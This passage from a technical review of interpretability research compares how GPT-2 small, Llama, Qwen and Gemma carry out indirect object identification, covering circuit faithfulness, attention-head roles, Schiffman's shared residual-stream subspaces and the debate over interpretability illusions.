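|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name is the top prediction | 92% | 99% | 83% | 71% |
| Score of the best method | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Score of random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

By this measure, the circuits found in the newer models are about as good as those in GPT-2 small. The best methods for finding them were mostly versions of edge attribution patching, including EAP-IG.

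However, a good score doesn't require a circuit small enough to understand. If a method's circuits failed completely with less than 1% of the model's edges but matched the model perfectly with more, the method would score about 0.01. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly a million edges, so 1% is about 10,000 edges.

The test counted any continuation other than the correct name as wrong, so Llama's 71% accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that it confuses the two names.

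The second part of the benchmark concerns what information particular components carry. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues used only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. They left the identification of heads in the other three models to future submissions.

### Does each model have a single IOI circuit?

A circuit found on one kind of IOI sentence may not work on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their standard sentences have two names, in either order. They also made these variants:

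- **Passive:** "John was given drink by" (answer: "Mary").
- **Extra mention:** "Mary was talking on the phone" comes before the final clause.
- **Three names:** Mary, John and Sam go to the store, then "John and Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "Sam").
- **Letters:** "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names, and the prompt ends with "Person".

For each kind of sentence, Rai and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5%, about 50,000 in Llama. They then tested each circuit on 200 other prompts, giving every edge outside the circuit its value from a sentence in which a random name replaced the second "John". A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every edge corrupted, though scores can exceed 1.

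The table compares the circuit found on standard sentences with the circuit found on each variant. On standard sentences, the first circuit scored 0.90 in Llama and 0.93 in Qwen.

| Test sentences | Llama, standard circuit | Llama, variant's own circuit | Qwen, standard circuit | Qwen, variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object first | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| Subject first | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
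| Passive | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Extra mention | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Three names | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In each model, a single circuit works about equally well on both name orders and on the passive. In the passive sentences Mary is the giver rather than the recipient, so the circuit probably selects the name that isn't repeated, as in GPT-2 small, instead of identifying the recipient.

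The standard circuit does much worse on sentences with three names, but the three-name circuits still scored 0.98 in Llama and 0.95 in Qwen on standard sentences. Three-name sentences thus seem to need the same connections plus some others, perhaps to keep attention off two repeated names instead of one. Llama and Qwen can also complete these sentences correctly, which GPT-2 small mostly cannot. They answered at least 98% of the three-name prompts correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-2 small.

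Letters are the best candidate for a separate mechanism, because the circuits failed to transfer in either direction in all three models. On standard sentences, the letter circuit scored only 0.79 in Llama and 0.66 in Qwen. This may be because the prompt ends with "Person", which always comes right before a letter earlier in the text. Induction heads could use that pattern to attend from END directly to the letters, which they can't do when the prompt ends with "to".

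Rai and colleagues compared seven pairs of sentence types in each model. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit from one type performed worse on the other type than that type's own circuit, by more than sampling noise in the test prompts could explain.

| Circuits that transferred | Llama | Qwen | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Only one | 4 pairs | 4 pairs | 6 pairs |
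| Neither | 2 pairs | 1 pair | 1 pair |

These counts overstate how much the mechanisms differ. Llama's circuit for sentences with the indirect object first scored 0.85 both on those sentences and on sentences with the subject first. It counts as a failure only because the circuit for subject-first sentences scored 0.99 on the latter. The noise estimate also leaves out variation in the circuit search. Circuits found on separate halves of the same data had an edge overlap of only 0.58. The overlap between the circuits for standard and letter sentences was lower, at 0.38 in Llama and 0.39 in Qwen, but far above the 0.03 expected by chance.

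Circuits with different edges can still use the same heads. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), GPT-2 small kept its core IOI heads when the prompt changed, and the circuit adapted mainly by adding input edges. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true of Llama or Qwen.

A circuit with a high faithfulness score can also contain several mechanisms. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored 0.04 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.15 on addition. When Rai and colleagues searched on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.84 on IOI. About 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A faithful IOI circuit in Llama could likewise combine separate mechanisms for different kinds of sentences.

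### From connections to heads

Some automated methods select heads instead of edges, which makes their results easier to compare with the GPT-2 small circuit. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, gave each component an adjustable mask m, so that its output becomes

m × (output on the original sentence) + (1 − m) × (output on a corrupted sentence)

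They trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while setting as many masks as possible to zero. For IOI, 58 of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B remained, mostly in late layers, compared with about 34 of 144 in GPT-2 small.

The heads' concentration in late layers is consistent with many of them being name movers, but Haider and colleagues inferred this role from position and did not test it. In GPT-2 small, negative name movers and backup heads are also in late layers, and S-inhibition heads are only slightly earlier. The search provides causal evidence that the 58 heads are sufficient as a group, but not that any one of them copies names.

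*Causal Head Gating* (2025) uses a similar approach on the Llama 3 family, with a learned gate for each head. It sorts heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that make no difference. These categories are too broad to identify IOI roles, since a name mover, an S-inhibition head and an induction head could all count as helpful.

### What studies of individual heads have tested

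In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest test of IOI roles outside the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They studied BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. They used path patching to find the important heads, then checked the heads' roles with Wang and colleagues' measures.

In BLOOM, mostly the same heads performed the same functions in English and Chinese. The Chinese-language model also had a circuit much like GPT-2 small's. One difference was that it had a copy suppression head instead of negative name movers. This head lowers the score of the repeated name and gets its information directly from the duplicate-token heads rather than through the S-inhibition heads.

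The results from BLOOM and CPM-distilled are good evidence that the circuit can arise from quite different training data. They make similar heads in Llama or Qwen more plausible, but neither model belongs to those families.

Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, but on verb tense rather than indirect object identification. In English, the model had to complete sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with the past tense. Chinese verbs don't change form, so in the Chinese version it only had to repeat the verb.

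Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 raised the scores of the target verb and related words in both languages. When Zhang and colleagues ablated them, the correct verb fell by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of possible next words in English and 202 in Chinese. This is causal evidence that they act as copying heads, and they might also act as name movers. But they also promote synonyms and similarly spelled words, and the researchers did not test them on names.

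*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of causal evidence by tracing why heads attend where they do in IOI sentences. It covers Gemma 2 2B as well as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Before attention weights are scaled to add up to one, a head's score for attending from position d to position s is

x_dᵀ Ω x_s

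Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The researchers split Ω into pairs of directions. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. They remove signals, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention weight falls below 2.5 times what it would be if the head attended equally to every position. In a 15-token sentence, that threshold is about 0.17. They then repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote the signals.

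The procedure refines the one in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). In Gemma, the older version produced IOI circuits with an average of 7,086 edges, while the new one produces circuits with 215. That is only somewhat more than the 154 edges in the corresponding GPT-2 small circuits. Gemma's circuits are harder to interpret, though. The researchers had a language model describe each signal and then tested the description on new text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma.

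Franco and colleagues trace each circuit back from components that directly affect the answer, so some of the late heads in Gemma's circuits may be name movers. But their causal test covers where a head attends, not what it writes, and they did not sort Gemma's heads into IOI roles.

In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 received markedly different signals depending on which name came first. Gemma processed translated IOI sentences with many of the same components it used for the English ones, but some of the signals were specific to a language. Identifying Gemma's name movers would therefore not show whether they respond to the same information in every sentence.

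Path patching has worked in Llama models on another task, tracking objects. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Llama-7B is given a description of which object is in each box and then has to name the contents of one box. Path patching on 300 examples found a circuit made of four groups of heads. With only this circuit intact, the model was right 66% of the time, the same as the full model, while random circuits scored 0%. The same heads also do the task in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B.

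This shows that the method can find a working circuit in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the task requires matching an object to a label rather than detecting a repeated name, so the four groups can't be treated as equivalent to the IOI classes.

Results on such tasks may not carry over from one model family to another. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model does not use queries and keys to link objects with labels in the way Gemma does. Llama may have been weak at the task, but the result was similar when the analysis included only questions it had answered correctly.

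### Which roles have causal evidence?

The table lists the main head-level evidence, including some results from earlier sections.

| Model | Heads | Causal test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58 heads, mostly late | Pruning on IOI | The role of each head |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.18, which attends to names | None of its role | What it writes |
| Llama-7B | Four groups | Path patching on object tracking | Any role in IOI |
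| Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b | Induction heads that copy tokens or whole words | Patching and ablation on repeated text | Their part in IOI |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 21.3, 21.4, 21.13 | Ablation on copying verbs | Whether they copy names |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 25.9, 19.6 | Patching on IOI | What they attend to and write |
| Gemma 2 2B | Heads in the traced circuits | Removal of the signals behind their attention | Their IOI roles |

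There appears to be no causal evidence that any of the seven classes of heads in the GPT-2 small circuit contributes to IOI in Llama models. The closest evidence is for induction heads, which Feucht and colleagues showed copy text in two Llama models. They did not show that these heads pass information to later heads about which name is repeated.

The evidence is weakest for S-inhibition heads. The path-patching test for them requires knowing which heads are name movers, and nobody has identified those in Llama yet. The closest result is from OLMo 1B, which has a Llama-style architecture. Xu ablated the heads in OLMo 1B that had the S-inhibition attention pattern, and IOI accuracy fell, but Xu did not test whether those heads influence any name movers.

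### Why the work is harder in these models

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, about seven times as many as GPT-2 small, and about 50 times as many pairs of heads that could be connected. The work on Llama-7B shows that path patching one head at a time is still possible. Testing every edge separately takes much more compute, and Rai and colleagues did so only in GPT-2 small. For the larger models, they used gradient-based estimates.

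Shared keys and values cause a more specific problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values. A researcher can still patch the queries of a single name mover to find S-inhibition heads. But the next step, patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, would change the input to all four heads in a group unless each head were first given its own copy. Venkatesh's ablations in Qwen2.5 had this problem.

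Another difficulty is that the standard test compares the scores of two single-token names, but a name that is one token for Llama may be two for Gemma. The first token of a multi-token name doesn't fully identify it. Xu, like Mueller and colleagues, avoided this problem by using only names that are single tokens in every model tested. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves multi-token names untested.

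Attention patterns are also less informative when many heads attend mostly to the first token. Xu reports that such heads make up 43 to 78% of heads in models with about a billion active parameters, with higher shares in the OLMo family than in Pythia. Such a head might attend only slightly to "Mary" and still matter if its output there is strong.

Even tests that use only a head's weights need changes, because these models encode position differently from GPT-2. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream at the start, while Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so how well a query matches a key depends on how far apart the two tokens are. To handle this, Franco and colleagues applied the rotation to the residual streams instead, which let them analyze a single matrix Ω for each head at any distance.

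## Do models share the computation when their heads differ?

Six models from four families seem to do IOI through small subspaces of the residual stream at the same two positions, S2 and END. The relation between the two subspaces is also partly the same in all six. Schiffman reports this for GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. This is the broadest evidence so far that such models share part of the computation and not just similar heads, but it doesn't show which heads are involved. The IOI result comes from a version of the paper dated November 2026. The ICML 2026 abstract reports results for the same six models only on subject-verb agreement.

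### The case against comparing heads

Training scores only a model's output, so two models can compute the same thing with very different weights. Schiffman takes an exact version of this point from control theory. Every linear system has a smallest equivalent that gives the same output for every input, and all equivalents of that size differ only in their choice of coordinates. Comparing them coordinate by coordinate would show many differences, none of which affect the output. On this view, a list of attention heads describes one implementation, and we should instead look for what stays the same across implementations.

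Schiffman first tested the idea on three tiny transformers that differed only in their random seeds, each trained to predict sequences from a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. In each model, 3 of the 64 dimensions were enough to match the full model's accuracy of 74.8%, and removing them reduced accuracy to about 25%, or chance. The three subspaces were almost at right angles to one another, with an overlap of about 3%. Yet the rule for moving from one step to the next within the subspace was nearly identical in all three models, and it matched the rule that generated the data.

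Evidence from GPT-2 small also suggests that single heads are too small a unit. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched for a direction at END that carries the order of the names. They patched along it from one sentence to another and counted how often the model's answer changed as expected. The best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 0% in the output of any single layer 8 head. S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, but even together their success rate stayed below 20%.

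This test is strict because it counts only complete changes of answer. Four S-inhibition heads share the signal, so altering one could shift the logit difference a lot without reversing its sign. The 0% result means that no single head controls the answer, but the heads may still carry information about it.

### How to extract a core

Schiffman calls the subspace that carries a task its core. The search for one starts from pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated, such as "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to" after the same opening clause. It has four steps:

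1. Record the residual stream at a chosen position and layer for both sentences, and subtract one from the other. The differences form the rows of a matrix H.
2. Define the margin as the logit of one name minus the logit of the other. Compute its gradient with respect to the same residual stream, which shows which small changes would affect the answer most. The gradients form the rows of a matrix J.
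3. Multiply the two matrices and split the product into components, ordered from strongest to weakest: HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ.
4. Keep the first r columns of U, written Uᵣ. The core is the r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of HᵀUᵣ.

Each core direction is thus a weighted sum of observed differences, chosen so that the differences are large and affect the answer.

If h is the residual stream, μ its average and P the projection onto the core, there are three ways to test the core:

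- **Keep:** μ + P(h − μ)
- **Remove:** h − P(h − μ)
- **Flip:** h − 2P(h − μ)

For an invented example, suppose that the residual stream has only two dimensions and that two pairs of sentences produce these values:

| | First name is correct | Second name is correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (7, 3) | (−3, 1) | (10, 2) |
| Pair 2 | (−3, 3) | (7, 1) | (−10, 2) |

Let the margin be the second coordinate minus 2, so the gradient is always (0, 1). The dot product of each difference with the gradient is 2 for both pairs. The weighted sum is 2 × (10, 2) + 2 × (−10, 2) = (0, 8), so the core is the second axis. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, would give the first axis, even though that axis has no effect on the answer.

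The average of the four states is (2, 2). The state (7, 3) has a margin of +1. Keeping only the core gives (2, 3) and leaves the margin at +1. Removing the core gives (7, 2), with a margin of 0. Flipping the core gives (7, 1), with a margin of −1, which favors the other name.

Schiffman measures performance by AUC, the probability that a random sentence whose answer is the first name has a higher margin than a random sentence whose answer is the second. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the model always prefers the wrong name.

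### A core at END alone

Schiffman first looked for cores at END only. The best layer was between 61% and 88% of the way through each model, and the cores had 7 to 21 dimensions. Keeping only the core left the AUC at 1.000 in every model, and flipping it lowered the AUC to 0.015 or less. Flipping only the strongest direction had less effect, giving an AUC of 0.36 in GPT-2 Small and more than 0.94 in the other models.

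Removing the core did much less damage, leaving an AUC of 0.80 in GPT-2 Medium and at least 0.95 in the other five models. Suppose the core adds 3 to the margin and later layers add 1 by reading the earlier words again. Removing the core leaves a margin of 1, which still favors the right name, while flipping the core gives −3 + 1 = −2, which favors the wrong one. The core can therefore control the answer even when the model could get it right without the core.

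AUC may also understate the damage, because it depends only on how the margins rank. If every margin shrank to a quarter of its size, the AUC would stay at 1.

### Cores at S2 and END together

Schiffman then extracted cores at both S2 and END, using 12,000 pairs built from 165 sentence frames. The smallest cores that preserved the answer when kept and reversed it when flipped had 6 to 51 dimensions in total. Removing both cores brought performance close to chance only when they were larger, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total, or 1.6 to 4.8% of the size of the residual stream.

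Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, with the S2 core at layer 8 of 32 and the END core at layer 23. Keeping and flipping required 16 dimensions at S2 and 8 at END. Removal required 32 at S2 and 35 at END, a total of 67, or 1.6% of the stream's dimensions. The table shows the AUC for the larger cores needed for removal.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Both kept | Both removed | S2 flipped | END flipped |
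|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences used to choose the size | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| New sentence frames and names | 1.000 | 0.647 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
| Wang and colleagues' templates | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.071 | 0.000 |

Flipping either core alone reverses the answer almost every time, including on new sentences. The removal result is weaker. The 0.550 is partly a product of the method, because Schiffman chose the smallest cores whose removal brought the AUC down to 0.55. The scores on new sentences are a fairer test:

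| Model | Dimensions (S2 + END) | AUC after removal, sizing sentences | New frames and names | Wang and colleagues' templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 14 + 2 | 0.526 | 0.608 | 0.547 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 12 + 37 | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 Large | 24 + 38 | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 + 35 | 0.550 | 0.647 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64 + 79 | 0.549 | 0.691 | 0.706 |
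| Qwen2.5 32B | 60 + 48 | 0.549 | 0.679 | 0.601 |

The three newer models retain some ability to choose the right name after removal, so cores of this size are not fully necessary in them. On Wang and colleagues' templates, removing larger cores brought the AUC closer to chance (0.5), to 0.51 in Llama with 48 dimensions at each site, 0.54 in Qwen with 64 and 0.55 in Gemma with 128.

The exact sizes mean little because the strength of the core's directions falls off gradually. Each direction is usually only 1 to 8% stronger than the next, so there is no natural cutoff. For subject-verb agreement, however, one direction is so much stronger than the rest that the core has a single dimension in all six models.

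Removing a random subspace of the same size as the core left the AUC at 0.98 or higher in every model. Passing the keep test is not strong evidence, because subspaces chosen by PCA passed it about as well as the cores did, with AUCs of at least 0.97. PCA did worse on the other tests. In Llama, removing the PCA subspaces had no effect on the AUC, and flipping the PCA subspace at END lowered the AUC only to 0.49, compared with 0.000 for the core.

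The keep test restricts the residual stream at two positions, each in a single layer. The rest of the model works as usual, so later heads can still read "Mary" at its own position. Even a perfect score would therefore not mean that 67 dimensions do the whole task in Llama.

### From the repeated name to the answer

To find out how the two cores are related, Schiffman fitted a matrix A that predicts the difference between two sentences at END from their difference at S2:

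difference in END core ≈ A × (difference in S2 core)

Schiffman fitted the matrix A on 4,000 pairs without any interventions. Schiffman then replaced the S2 core in one sentence with that of its partner, ran the rest of the model, and compared the actual change at END with the prediction. A explained 61 to 87% of the change, depending on the model, and about 0% when fitted on shuffled pairs. This is good evidence that the S2 core affects the END core in a regular way, because A predicted the effects of an intervention it had not been fitted on.

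Another experiment suggests that the S2 core contains information about both the repeated name's position and its identity. Schiffman built an artificial change by adding a fixed direction, the same for all names, that depends on whether the first or second name is repeated, to the difference between the two names. The combined change reversed the answer in all six models, with AUCs below 0.03. Neither part did so reliably alone. The fixed direction gave AUCs from 0.45 to 1, and the name difference gave 0.31 to 0.98.

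These parts resemble the position signal and the token signal in GPT-2 small. The match isn't exact, because reversing the position signal in the S-inhibition heads' output was enough to make GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name. But the GPT-2 small experiment changed the signal at END, after the S-inhibition heads had processed it, whereas this one changed it at S2.

Schiffman also tested whether one model's matrix works in another. The cores have different sizes and coordinates, so this requires translation. To use GPT-2 Small's matrix in Llama, for example, one translates a change in Llama's S2 core into GPT-2 Small's coordinates, applies A, and translates the result into Llama's END core:

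A(transferred) = T(END) × A × T(S2)

The translations are also linear. Schiffman fitted them on half of 652 sentence pairs that all six models could process, and tested the result on the other half. The table shows the percentage of the change at END that each matrix explained. The second row gives the average for the matrices from the other five models.

| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
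|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own matrix | 87% | 61% | 74% | 81% | 83% | 79% |
| Transferred matrices | 89% | 50% | 50% | 63% | 59% | 51% |

On average, a transferred matrix explained 60% of the change, compared with 77% for a model's own matrix. With shuffled translations, a transferred matrix explained about 0%. GPT-2 Small raises the average, perhaps because its END core has only two dimensions to predict. Without GPT-2 Small, the averages are 55% and 76%.

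The matrices share more than a single switch between "first name" and "second name". If they shared only that, one fixed direction would predict the change at END as well as the transferred matrices do. Instead, the transferred matrices removed 49% of the error that the best fixed direction left, and the models' own matrices removed 69%.

### How the cores relate to the heads

The two sites, S2 and END, fit the circuit in GPT-2 small. Duplicate-token and induction heads mark the repeated name at S2, and the model selects the answer at END.

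The layers of the cores also fit the order of the heads in the circuit. Schiffman appears to count layers from one, which would put GPT-2 Small's S2 core right after layer 5 in the numbering used for heads. By then, all three duplicate-token heads and three of the four induction heads have run, but no S-inhibition head has. The END core would come right after layer 8, between the last S-inhibition head and the first name mover. The END core has two dimensions, and Makelov and colleagues found a single direction that carries the position signal at the same point.

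In GPT-2 Medium, the S2 core would be right after layer 11, just before the first inhibition head (12.3). But the END core would be after layer 19, when all six main movers have written their output. It may therefore contain the chosen name rather than a signal that directs the movers' attention. This could explain why it has 37 dimensions instead of 2, since distinguishing many names takes more directions than distinguishing first from second. If so, the END cores of these two models represent different stages of the task, even though they are at the same position.

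We can't make this comparison for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, because nobody has identified name movers or S-inhibition heads in them. Schiffman did not trace the cores to particular heads in any of the models. One way would be to measure which heads write to the core, as Makelov and colleagues did for their direction in GPT-2 small.

### When a subspace misleads

Intervening on a subspace can change the answer as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network that copies its input x. The network has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

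Suppose that the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we patch from a run with input 5. Patching the third value gives an output of 5, as it should. But patching along the sum of the first two directions gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch activates the second value, which is normally inactive, through variation in the first value, which is irrelevant to the output.

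The same thing can happen inside an MLP. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so changes along at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their misleading direction in the layer 8 MLP that has no effect, the direction's effect on the logit difference fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A similar correction to the direction in the residual stream lowered its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

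Using more dimensions did not solve the problem. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP had an effect of 62%, which fell to 17% after the correction. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect than the original when they used an MLP with random weights.

Wu and colleagues reject the term "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information. They show that the correction would also reject the third value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. They also note that the 46.7% effect corresponds to a change in only 4.2% of answers.

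Their first point shows that the correction can't identify misleading directions by itself. But it doesn't explain the result with random weights, since a random MLP has learned nothing about names. The low rate of changed answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several components share the task and changing one would rarely reverse the answer.

Schiffman's cores are less prone to this problem than directions found inside an MLP. They are in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because every component's output at a position passes through it. The extraction also favors directions along which activations vary in practice. In the copying network, every difference between two inputs is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so the core could not include the inactive second value. In a real model, activations vary at least slightly in most directions, so the extraction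 only partly protects against the problem.

Removing or flipping a core can still produce activations that no ordinary sentence would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common with such interventions. Keeping the altered activations closer to natural ones reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. Schiffman also acknowledges that the tests don't guarantee natural activations.

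### Does a shared map mean a shared mechanism?

The matrix A relates what a model stores at S2 to what it stores at END, but it doesn't describe the steps in between. One model could use S-inhibition heads to direct name movers to the right position. Another could copy the repeated name to END and then lower its score. Similar matrices could describe both models if they stored the same information at S2 and END.

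All six models learned from large amounts of human text, and they all have to represent which names occur and which one repeats. If they represent these facts roughly linearly, linear translations between their representations should work fairly well. The shuffled control shows that the translations need real correspondences between sentences, but not that the models get from S2 to END by the same steps.

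The cores at END seem to share more than the correct name. For these cores only, Schiffman removed everything that the task's variables and the sentence template could predict, then looked for the most similar directions in each pair of models. These directions had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. This result again concerns what the cores contain rather than how the models computed it.

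Flexible translations would make the comparison meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves its task if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They then looked in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters for a simple IOI algorithm that determines which of the two names is repeated, then outputs the other. With non-linear mappings, they got a perfect match even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Schiffman's use of linear translations therefore makes the transfer result more meaningful, though the study doesn't report a control that tests transfer from an untrained model.

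A related problem arises in model stitching, which connects part of one network to part of another through a fitted layer. *Model Stitching* (2023) suggests that the combined network may produce accurate results even when the fitted layer gives the second network a representation very different from its usual one. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also warns that judging the connection only by its output can be too lenient. It proposes instead training the fitted layer so that the combined network imitates the second network's internal activations.

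Schiffman's transfer test compares internal activations, but only at END. A stronger test would follow the change through the layers between S2 and END and check whether it develops in the same way in each model. Another would train two models to do IOI by mechanisms known to differ, then check whether a matrix still transfers between them. If it did, a transfer score of 60% could reflect either a shared mechanism or only shared information.
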